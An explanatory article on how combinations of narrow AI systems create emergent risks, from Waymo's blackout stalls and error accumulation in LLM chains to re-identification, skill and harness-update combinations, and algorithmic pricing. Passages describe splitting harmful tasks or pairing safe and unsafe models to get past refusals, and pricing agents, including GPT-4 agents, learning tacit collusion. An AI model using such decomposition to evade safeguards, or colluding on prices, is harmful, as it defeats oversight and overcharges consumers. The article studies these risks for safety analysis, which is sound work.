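# How combinations of narrow AI systems can create risks that no single component has

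## What does it mean for a system to have a risk that none of its parts has?

Most AI systems in use do a limited job, such as setting the price of a hotel room or steering a car. Engineers test these systems one at a time, but they also connect them, so that one program acts on another's output. The connected programs can behave in ways that nobody saw when each ran separately. An emergent risk is a possible harm that comes from combining the programs and that none of them would cause alone.

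The subject matters to AI safety because one proposal for controlling AI is to keep every system limited. If connections between systems can cause harm, limiting each system is not enough, and someone also has to check the combined system. People disagree about how far this worry extends. Evidence that driverless cars can cause a jam is not evidence that a group of programs can have a purpose of its own.

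### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) later told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its driverless taxis operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Their software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it first sends a request to a remote human helper to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly.

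For the first few hours this worked. In Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from the days after the outage, the company counted more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars got across that day, and added that the same approach had worked in smaller outages. Around 5 p.m. the requests began to outrun the helpers, of whom Waymo has about 70, as The Voice of San Francisco reported. Answers came late, cars stood still at junctions, and just before 6 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of them with other causes than dark signals. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. (The authority's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stops, since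 Waymo had only 829 cars there.)

A car behaves normally when it pauses at a dark junction until someone confirms the way is clear, and so does a helper who takes a minute over each request. The problem was how long the cars waited, which depended on how many other cars had sent requests at the same moment. That wait can rise abruptly even if the cars and helpers stay the same. In a hypothetical fleet with 70 helpers who each clear one request a minute, hardly any car waits when 60 requests arrive each minute. At 80 requests a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute, so after half an hour it holds 300 cars and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach a helper.

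Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, drew attention in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, a jam that is hard to clear with an approach that treats each car as independent. Smith also wrote that a car arguably deserves a lower rating for automation if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. On that view, the fault is in the car. This view has some merit, because a car that pulled over by itself when no answer came would have done far less harm. But the flaw did little harm as long as answers came quickly, so a test of one car on an ordinary day would probably have missed it.

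### Components and their connections

A component is one model, program or tool that someone can build, test and switch off by itself, such as the driving software in a Waymo car. A composition connects components so that the output of one affects another, and it can include people, such as Waymo's helpers. The components don't have to be wired together. In August 2024, parked Waymo cars woke their neighbours at 4 a.m. by honking at each other, because each had a feature that sounds the horn when another car reverses too close. Waymo told CBS News that the feature "has been working great in the city", but the company had not expected it to go off so often in its own parking lots.

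A pipeline is a composition in which outputs pass along a fixed chain. For example, one model extracts the figures from a report, the next summarises them, and another writes the letter. A scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is the software around a model that lets it act repeatedly, use tools and keep memory. An ecosystem has no common designer. Its components have different owners but still affect one another, as the pricing programs of competing shops do. Any of these can contain a feedback loop, in which a system's output later becomes its input. The blackout probably had one, since stationary cars added to the congestion and Waymo lists congestion among the causes of further stops. The company did not report how many stops happened this way.

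People use "narrow" in two senses. A program that can only set prices is narrow in ability. A general language model instructed only to check invoices is narrow by assignment, but it can still write code and plan a trip, and it keeps those abilities when someone connects it to other models. Suppose five such models, each with one small job, together break into a computer. Quite possibly any one of them could have done it alone under different instructions. The break-in would then show that the instructions failed to confine the models, but it would not be evidence that limited abilities add up to a greater one. To get that evidence, researchers would have to use systems that are narrow in ability, or run the strongest model alone with the same tools and time and see it fail. Any harm that pricing programs do together does come from limited parts, but overcharging takes so little ability that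 it doesn't show they have gained a greater ability together.

### Emergence and accumulation

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, calls a behaviour emergent when a system of interacting parts exhibits it but none of the parts does when viewed individually. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) adds the condition that the behaviour cannot be deduced or explained from that of the single components. Read strictly, this condition might exclude the blackout, since anyone who knew the rule, the number of cars and the number of helpers could have calculated the queue. The looser definition is more useful for safety, because a foreseeable harm is still a harm, and testing the cars one by one would have missed this one.

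Both definitions exclude accumulation, in which small faults that each component already has add up. For example, if eight summarisers work in a chain and each keeps 95% of the facts it receives, about 66% of the facts remain at the end (0.95⁸). Losing a third of the facts may matter a great deal to the reader, but a test of any single summariser would reveal that it loses one fact in twenty.

In an experiment, Hammond and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. An older model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and tried to answer the original questions after each rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The drop is large, but a steady loss of about 6% per rewrite would produce it, so accumulated small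 losses are enough to explain it. Both models are also old, and their error rates are weak evidence about those of current models.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) ran a longer test on newer models in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave a model a real working document, such as an accounting ledger, asked for a complicated edit, then asked it to reverse the edit. A perfect model would return the original. After ten round trips, or twenty edits, three leading models of early 2026 had lost a quarter of the content on average. The table compares their scores with those predicted by repeatedly multiplying the first round trip's score by itself.

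| Model | Score after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |

All three lost less than multiplication predicts, so there is no sign here of an extra harm that only the chain produces. The averages fall smoothly, but Laban and colleagues traced about 80% of the damage to rare round trips in which the score fell by ten points or more at once, while other rounds came out nearly perfect. A short test can also mislead. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, 91.5% and 91.1%, but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%. The result can therefore surprise someone who tests one step and multiplies, but it is still accumulation, because every edit ran as a separate session and a single edit can already produce the kind of fault that causes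 the damage.

Small faults may also push the meaning in the same direction. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports and checked whether the wording had become more certain, as when a possible sign of lung disease turns into a definite one. With one Claude 4.5 model, certainty rose in 20% of examples after one pass and 40% after five. A doctor who sees only the last version may read a firmer diagnosis than the radiologist wrote, but the bias is already present in the first pass.

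The long waits during the blackout came from the queue, which a single car cannot form, so this arithmetic does not predict them. One car's wait on an ordinary day is close to zero, and multiplying it by the size of the fleet does not give a wait of several minutes for each car.

### An older idea from engineering

Researchers had studied this problem in industrial accidents for decades before anyone connected language models to each other. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow came to argue that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in some technologies. His book *Normal Accidents* identifies two features of such technologies. One is interactive complexity, the potential for unplanned or unexpected interactions between components. The other is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part quickly alters others, so operators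 have little time to understand what is happening. Perrow also warned that precautions add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. Waymo's confirmation requests fit this warning, since the company introduced them "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think Perrow was too pessimistic. They read him as considering only one engineering remedy, redundancy (backups and duplicate safeguards), which does make a system more complex. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control does this by separating sectors, limiting handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues add that accidents can happen when no component has failed, a possibility Perrow discussed less.

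Nancy Leveson, one of the three, built an approach to engineering on that last point. Leveson wrote in *Engineering a Safer World* that "safety is a system property, not a component property," and that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. One of the book's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The people who planned the ship, the harbour and the timetable each made sensible decisions given what they knew. A component did fail, since the crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. But a sister ship had once sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its doors open and arrived safely. The *Herald* also had an undivided car deck, where water could run to one side, and shallow water and the ship's speed probably made matters worse.

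### Hazards, capabilities and goals

People who warn about combinations of AI systems may be making any of three claims, and the claims need very different amounts of evidence.

The most modest claim is that a composition can be hazardous, meaning that it does damage none of its components would do alone. One well-documented case is enough to show this, provided that someone has traced the damage to the interaction. The blackout is such a case, and so is the far larger flash crash of 2010, in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes while trading programs reacted to one another.

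A bigger claim is that a combination of systems can have new capabilities. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a termite colony, which builds mounds proficiently even though a single termite may be unable to build one. They expect dangerous capabilities to emerge when a group overcomes the limits that kept each member safe, such as a narrow field of work or a lack of memory and long-term planning. They imagine combining a tool that plans research with one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. Together the tools could repeatedly propose, test and improve compounds, and might arrive at dangerous ones far beyond the reach of any single tool. This is a conjunctive dependency, which means that the result requires two or more capabilities together.

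Actor-critic methods in machine learning show that limited parts can combine into a more capable system. One part picks actions without looking ahead and another only judges them, but together they can learn to plan for the long term. This example doesn't establish how much this happens in practice. The planner in a chemistry workflow, for instance, is now likely to be a general language model that has merely been assigned a narrow task, in which case much of the planning ability existed before the parts were connected.

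The boldest claim is that a composition can have goals of its own. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do, which avoids the question of what a group really wants. We can predict a termite colony's behaviour very well by supposing that it wants a mound, but supposing the same of a single termite explains little about that termite. A group is a collective agent if we can predict its joint behaviour well by treating it as one agent with one goal, and there are more formal tests for this. Goals in this sense do not depend on ability, so a group could have a goal that it is bad at achieving.

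Their AI example is hypothetical. Moderation programs on a social network, each built only to raise engagement or filter out unwelcome posts, might together shift users' political views. That would be harmful, but a steady drift alone does not amount to a goal. Better evidence of a goal would be a group that found another way to the same result after someone blocked the first. The blackout provides no such evidence. Assuming that the fleet wanted to block the streets would not have helped anyone predict its behavior, and in over 96% of the long stops the car eventually drove on by itself.

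As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no cases of collective agency among advanced AI agents. They knew of cases in simpler systems, such as a swarm of robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central coordination, but none that posed an obvious risk.

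## Why can parts that pass their own tests form an unsafe system?

It took hundreds of cars to overwhelm Waymo's helpers, but two components can be enough to cause harm that neither could cause alone. In one of the clearest cases, the components are two ordinary files of personal data rather than programs.

### Two files that identify patients

Suppose a hospital removes patients' names from its records before sharing them with researchers, but leaves each patient's postcode, date of birth and sex next to the diagnosis. The town publishes a list of voters' names with the same three details. Someone who has both files can look for rows where the details match, and if only one person in town fits, they learn that person's diagnosis. This is a conjunctive dependency, because linking a name to a diagnosis requires both files.

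Sweeney (2000) made such a join in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, using real medical data and a voter list that covered five ZIP codes. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birth dates allow 365,000 combinations (2 × 5 × 365 × 100), but the list had only 54,805 voters. If each voter were equally likely to have any combination, about 86% of them would share theirs with nobody else on the list. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's laboratory, the first person identified this way was William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

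Estimates of how many people the three details single out differ a lot. Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* gives 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people, based on the 1990 census. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* gives 63%, based on the 2000 census. The population grew by only about 13% between the two censuses, so growth can't explain much of the gap. Even by the lower estimate, the three details are enough to single out most Americans. Replacing the ZIP code with the county, which is less precise, lowers the laboratory's estimate from 87% to 18%.

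To identify a person who is unique in this sense, an attacker still needs to get a file that includes the person's name. Sweeney's team later tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who share their genetic data publicly. Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that about 579 profiles included all three details and that the team named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of those names, allowing for nicknames.

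### Spera's theorem

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes this kind of failure in general terms. A capability is anything a system can do or obtain, such as searching a database or booking a flight. Each capability is a point in a diagram, and rules connect the points. A rule applies only when the system has all the capabilities the rule takes as inputs. The system then gains a new capability and keeps the old ones.

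An analyst can find every capability a system can reach by starting with the ones it has, applying every rule whose inputs are present, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. Mathematicians call the final collection the closure of the starting set. Spera illustrates the process with a travel assistant that begins with two capabilities, understanding a request and reading the customer's profile.

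| Round | What the assistant gains | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight search, hotel search, visa check | Understanding the request |
| 2 | Price comparison | The profile and both searches |
| 3 | Flight booking, hotel booking | The price comparison and, for flights, the visa check |
| 4 | Itinerary, insurance, local activities | One or both bookings |
| 5 | Discounted package | Both bookings and the insurance |

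An assistant that could only understand requests would gain the ability to run the two searches and the visa check, but nothing further, because the price comparison needs the customer's profile. One that could only read profiles would gain no other abilities. Neither could book anything alone, but if someone connected them, they could make bookings with the customer's money.

A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. The theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together give f.

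1. A component with only u₁ cannot fire the rule. Its closure is {u₁}, so it is safe.
2. A component with only u₂ cannot fire the rule either. Its closure is {u₂}, so it is safe too.
3. Together they have both inputs, and the rule fires. The closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

In the hospital example, u₁ is the file of diagnoses, u₂ is the voter list, and f is a list of diagnoses with names.

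Parts that pass their own tests can't form an unsafe system if every rule for producing a new capability has just one input. Any forbidden capability would then trace back to a single starting capability, and the component that brought it would have failed its own test. Testing the parts separately is enough in such a system, provided that the tester knows all the rules.

Spera grants that the example is minimal and the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known that two facts can imply something that neither implies alone. In *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera proved that the framework is equivalent to a simple form of the database language Datalog, in which the theorem becomes an example with one rule. Security researchers also had a related result. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), Franco and Gershenson credit Daryl McCullough with showing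 in 1988 that two systems can each count as secure and still form an insecure one when connected.

The model represents each capability as either present or absent, so it has no natural way to include the length of a queue, which was what mattered in the San Francisco blackout. Adding a capability in the model also never makes a set safer, but in a real system the added part may be a filter that blocks a dangerous step.

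### The cost of checking

Computing a closure is quick because the time grows in proportion to the size of the rule list, so anyone who knows the rules can check a particular combination before connecting its parts. Listing every combination to avoid in advance takes far more computation. Spera builds such a list from minimal unsafe sets, such as {u₁, u₂}, which are unsafe but would become safe if any one member were removed.

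The closure procedure provides a fast way to check whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set. This means computing the closure of the whole set, then computing it again with each member left out in turn, which takes 21 quick runs for a set of 20 capabilities. Spera therefore seems to be mistaken in classifying the problem as coNP-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases.

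The main difficulty is how many minimal unsafe sets there can be. Suppose a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients, and each ingredient has its own two tools, either of which can supply it. That is only 40 tools, but there are 2²⁰ ways to pick one tool per ingredient, so the list of minimal unsafe sets would have more than a million entries.

Spera makes a similar error in claiming that capabilities bring diminishing returns, meaning that adding one to a large set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside it. In the three-capability proof, adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, but adding it to {u₁} gains two, u₂ and f. The paper's guarantee about how well a simple step-by-step method chooses new capabilities depends on this claim, so it fails too. The theorem still holds because its proof uses neither faulty result.

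Checking is much harder when components exchange messages and overwrite their memories than in Spera's model, where a capability never disappears and the closure can only grow until it stops. Franco and Gershenson considered agents small enough for a tester to check each one completely. They proved that deciding whether a whole network of these agents is safe is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any coNP-complete problem. This is a worst-case result, and many actual networks may be easy to check.

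### Evidence from tools and add-ons

Spera found conjunctive dependencies in 42.6% of 900 records of AI systems using tools, taken from two public benchmarks. Some of these dependencies may be harmless, so 42.6% is not the share of records that were dangerous. The price comparison in the travel example, for instance, needs three inputs and harms nobody. Spera also writes that the figures do not show that any particular safety incident occurred.

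An automatic rule did the counting, and people checked about a tenth of the records. The source of the 42.6% figure is also unclear, because *Capability Safety as Datalog* attributes the same figure to sessions of a telecoms system. Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ, also has an interest in a provisional patent that covers the work's methods.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, examined how often harmless-looking skills combine into something risky. Skills are add-ons that give an AI agent the instructions and programs for a certain kind of job. The researchers collected 1,520 skills from a public registry and listed ten risky combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the internet. On their own, 651 of the skills had none of these combinations. An automatic scan flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills.

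Most of these warnings were false alarms. A person reviewed 200 of them, and from this sample Wang and colleagues estimate that about 18% point to a real risk. Under a further assumption about how the warnings overlap, roughly 4% of all pairs are risky. That is still thousands of pairs in one registry that a check of single skills would miss.

A risky combination also does no damage until an agent uses it. Wang and colleagues gave models suitable pairs of skills and a request to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to carry out the request in all 39 direct trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the researchers kept the request the same and varied the skills, compliance was highest with no skills installed. These were general models with tools, and the danger in this test depended mainly on whether the model would comply rather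 than on the pair of skills.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct demonstration in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. They studied scaffolds that update themselves by adding to their memory, rewriting their standing instructions or adopting new tools. In a simple example, one update adds Bob to the group of people who may use the bank accounts, and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Bob can get into that account only after both updates.

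The researchers kept only pairs in which each update was safe and useful by itself, then ran the agent with both updates. Of 1,411 such pairs, 43 were unsafe together. The rate was 1.5% on the largest set of tasks and 14% on a set of banking tasks. They also found 18 triples in which each update and each pair was safe, but all three updates together were unsafe.

Nobody designed these updates as an attack. Zhang and colleagues also examined what the agent did in each case, so a mistaken safety label alone did not count as a failure. These results are good evidence that separately tested changes can conflict, although all the tests used one model, Qwen3-32B, and the rates may be quite different for others. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With 100 entries each in memory, instructions and tools, there are 30,000 pairs and a million triples in which every entry is of a different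 kind.

### Combinations that people make on purpose

Attackers can deliberately look for unsafe combinations. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired skilled models that refuse harmful requests with less skilled models that often comply. One pair succeeded in writing code with a deliberate security flaw 43% of the time, while each of its two models succeeded less than 3% of the time when asked directly.

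That was the largest gain. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% in its best pair, and a third model rose only from 25% to 31%. A language model wrote the programming questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers. All these models are now long out of date. The stronger model could presumably have written the flawed code alone if it had not refused, so the pair bypassed a safeguard without gaining an ability that both models lacked.

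Later work found the same pattern. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reported that an attacker with a weak, unsafe model could do more by also using strong, safe ones. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested tool-using agents on 253 harmful tasks and found that they refused most tasks given whole but few of the pieces when the tasks were split up. Franco and Gershenson quote the refusal rates as 88.3% to 96.4% for whole tasks and 5.5% to 16.6% for pieces.

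One capable agent can do all the pieces in such a test, so the result shows that a model can miss the purpose of a job when it sees only part of it. At least one serious case has occurred outside the laboratory. Kothamasu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers misused the company's tool Claude Code. The campaign was attributed to a group called GTG-1002.

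### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Unstated assumptions are a second reason that tested parts can form an unsafe system. The hospital, for example, removed the names from its file and assumed that nobody could put them back. Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, describes how a system can fail even though engineers have verified everything they set out to verify.

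Sometimes the designers never thought of the requirement that the system violates. They may not even have been able to express it when they specified the parts. For example, a driverless car must not collide with anything, but "collision" has no meaning in the specification of a brake.

Engineers can also overlook an interaction. Suppose they verify that components A and B together do one job, and that A and C together do another. If C fails in a way that nobody considered, it may disturb the exchange between A and B, even though both work correctly. Rushby gives this as the reason the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines. The disturbance can also travel along a path that nobody planned. One of Rushby's examples is Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. In the crash of July 2000, a tyre burst, debris hit the wing, and a fuel tank ruptured.

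Franco and Gershenson give a mathematical version of this problem for agents that send messages. One agent sends the number 7 and stops. Another runs a dangerous program if it receives a 7 and otherwise does nothing. Each is safe alone, because the sender never runs a dangerous program and the receiver never gets a 7, but they are unsafe together. The same construction works for every other number, and a sender and a receiver with different numbers are safe together.

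So no list of approved agents can be exactly right, which is a problem for anyone who wants to certify agents one at a time. A list that includes both agents with the number 7 permits an unsafe pair, while leaving one of them out excludes an agent that would have been safe with almost any other partner.

The tester missed the dangerous program because they assumed that no messages would reach the receiver. Sending the receiver every number would have revealed it. Trust between components can go wrong in a similar way. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around skills that pass a sign of trust or permission to later skills. An agent may then accept data as safe, or an action as authorised, because of something an earlier skill produced for a different purpose.

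### When safety does compose

Engineers have worked since the early 1980s on a method for such problems, assume-guarantee reasoning. They write down what each component needs from its surroundings, which are its assumptions, and what it delivers in return, which are its guarantees. They then have to show that each component keeps its guarantees whenever its assumptions hold, and that the other components and the surroundings make those assumptions true. If the guarantees together rule out the harm, the whole system is safe. (Where two components rely on each other, the proof must also show that neither can be the first to fail.)

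In the hypothetical fleet, 70 helpers each clear one request a minute, so they can guarantee prompt answers if no more than 70 requests arrive each minute. A car can guarantee that it won't block a junction for long if it gets a prompt answer. Both guarantees therefore depend on the limit of 70 requests a minute, which nobody can guarantee in a city-wide power cut. The designers could have found this gap on paper. They could close it by having the car pull over by itself when no answer comes within a minute, so that its guarantee no longer depends on the helpers.

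Assume-guarantee reasoning is compatible with Spera's theorem, which is about parts that someone has declared safe without specifying what else may be present. Spera argues that the method deals with a different failure, because neither component in the theorem breaks a guarantee. I don't think that argument is sufficient, because the method can also catch broken assumptions.

A hospital that had written down its assumption that "nobody publishes names with these three details" could have checked that assumption against the voter list. Spera's other distinction has more merit. Assume-guarantee reasoning usually checks a fixed system against a chosen requirement, while a closure shows everything that a growing set of capabilities can reach, so it is useful when people keep installing new tools.

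The difficulty in practice is writing down the right assumptions. Rushby thinks engineers know how to derive a small system's properties from those of its parts, but that the methods don't scale to large systems. Rushby proposes reducing the number of ways parts can affect each other. Strict partitions can stop one component from writing into another's memory. Monitors can check assumptions while the system runs and shut down a component that breaks one. Rushby suggests that local properties may compose "reasonably safely" in such an environment.

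Guarantees are also difficult to give for language models. A supplier can guarantee a brake's force within stated limits, but no developer can yet guarantee that a general model will never produce a certain kind of output. Franco and Gershenson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent with unlimited memory, whether it will run a given dangerous program. Engineers can still prove properties of particular agents, or get a guarantee from the software around the model. For example, an agent with no network connection can't send a file over the internet, whatever the model writes.

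Someone must also have authority over all the parts. A company can set assumptions and guarantees for its own components, but shops don't guarantee to their rivals how their pricing programs will react to the rivals' programs.

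## What happens when pricing programs react to one another?

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. The biologist Michael Eisen found the cause by checking the page every day, and he described it in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, evidently because somebody had noticed.

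Each rule makes some business sense. Eisen supposed that profnath had the book and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Bordeebook perhaps didn't have a copy and was relying on its good reviews to attract a buyer. If so, it had to charge enough to cover buying the book from someone else.

One round of both rules multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. A book that starts at $100 costs about $1,078 after ten rounds and $23.4 million after 52, which takes less than two months at one round a day. Neither rule causes this growth alone. If the rival's price stays at $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83, bordeebook's sets one of $127.06, and the price stays there.

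Eisen also identified the general condition: the price keeps rising only if the product of the two factors is greater than one. If both sellers had undercut each other by profnath's margin, the product would have been 0.9966 and the price would have slowly fallen. The same condition applies when the programs respond to changes in each other's prices. Suppose program A moves its price by *a* dollars when B's price moves by one dollar, and B moves its price by *b* dollars when A's does. A disturbance of one dollar comes back as *ab* dollars after one round and (*ab*)ⁿ dollars after n rounds, so it grows if *ab* is above one and dies out if it is below. Even if one program overreacts, with a response of 2, the loop still settles if the other's response is 0.4, so an engineer who tests only one of the programs can't tell whether the loop will settle.

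A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral, and few people would pay millions for a textbook. Customers are at greater risk from programs that settle on inflated prices that people will still pay.

### How programs learn to keep prices high

When two shops sell similar goods, each can usually gain by charging slightly less than the other. Undercutting stops at the competitive price, where neither shop can earn more by changing its price alone. Both would earn more if they charged what a monopolist would. They can reach that higher price by forming a cartel, which is illegal. They can also reach it without any agreement if each expects the other to respond to a price cut with its own, which economists call tacit collusion.

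Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn to do this by trial and error. They simulated a market with two firms whose products differ slightly, so the cheaper firm doesn't win every customer. Each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. In every period, each program picks one of 15 prices. It remembers only both firms' prices from the previous period, so it can face 225 situations (15 × 15).

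The programs used a standard method named Q-learning. Each keeps a table of 3,375 numbers, one for every price in every situation, that estimate how much profit the price will bring in the long run. After each period the program updates the number for the price it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, determines how much one period's experience counts. The discount factor δ, which is below one, makes later profits count for less. A program mostly picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, and these random choices become rarer over time. It is not instructed to cooperate and cannot send messages.

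To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues compared the firms' average profit with two benchmarks:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0% under full competition and 100% when the firms earn as much as a monopolist. Across a wide range of settings, Δ was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

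High profits don't prove collusion, because the programs might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. So the researchers waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both had settled at 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95% of cases, this response made the forced cut unprofitable. After a small cut, both programs went below the forced price before recovering, which suggests they weren't merely drifting back to their earlier prices.

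Collusion also nearly disappeared under conditions that should prevent it. Programs without memory, which can't respond to a price cut, made only modest extra profits. When δ was lowered to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, Δ fell to 16%. Rounding to the nearest of the 15 prices could by itself produce a Δ of about 12%.

These programs are strictly narrow in ability, since they can only look up a price in a table. The threat that keeps prices high exists only in how they react to one another. This makes the experiment better evidence of an emergent risk than most tests with language models, provided something similar can happen in a real market.

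### Slow learning and the choice of algorithm

One reason to doubt that it can is that the programs learn slowly. With mid-range settings, they took 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is more than eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise much earlier and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But what a program learns about one rival is of limited use against another. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, although it recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

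The result also depends on the algorithm. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews the dispute. Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, found that prices can look collusive because the programs have explored too little. Asker and colleagues found that prices may end up competitive if a program also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. The forced price cuts partly answer the concern about exploration. So does a check by Calvano and colleagues, which found that programs in the main experiment lost an average of only 0.2% of their profit by not playing the best possible response to each other. Neither answers Asker's point. Q-learning programs can learn to collude, but a firm that picks a different algorithm may end up in a price war.

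### German petrol stations

Pricing software spread among German petrol stations around 2017. Stations there have to report their prices publicly, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these prices in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened to margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. They had no list of stations using the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four habits changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

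Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when local business was already changing. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that already had. A decision at the headquarters of Shell or Aral, for example, should have little to do with conditions on one street.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, give the main figures. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing, which suggests that the software did more than find better prices for each station separately. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and there they were almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. Adopters in these markets also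 became quicker to answer a rival's price cut, but no quicker to follow a price rise. (An earlier working paper, listed under Assad, had 9% for all adopters and 28% for markets with two stations, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction.)

This pattern fits tacit collusion well, but it doesn't show what the programs had learned, or whether neighbouring stations bought the same software from one supplier, which could have coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by the companies.

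In *Pricing Algorithms*, Friberg (2025) could see which software each Swedish station used. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, though they charged relatively more in the busy afternoon hours. This is weaker evidence against the German result than it might seem, because a few scattered adopters would mostly face rivals without AI, and in Germany margins didn't rise in small markets where only some stations had adopted it.

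### Pricing by language models

The objection about slow learning doesn't apply to language models, which are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had designed. In each period, each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation or retaliation.

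Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on harmless-looking wording in the prompt. When the prompt included a repeated instruction not to undermine profitability, profits came close to monopoly levels. When it included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, prices averaged about 1.69, still roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Telling the agents that earlier profit is better than later made almost no difference, although in theory impatience makes collusion harder.

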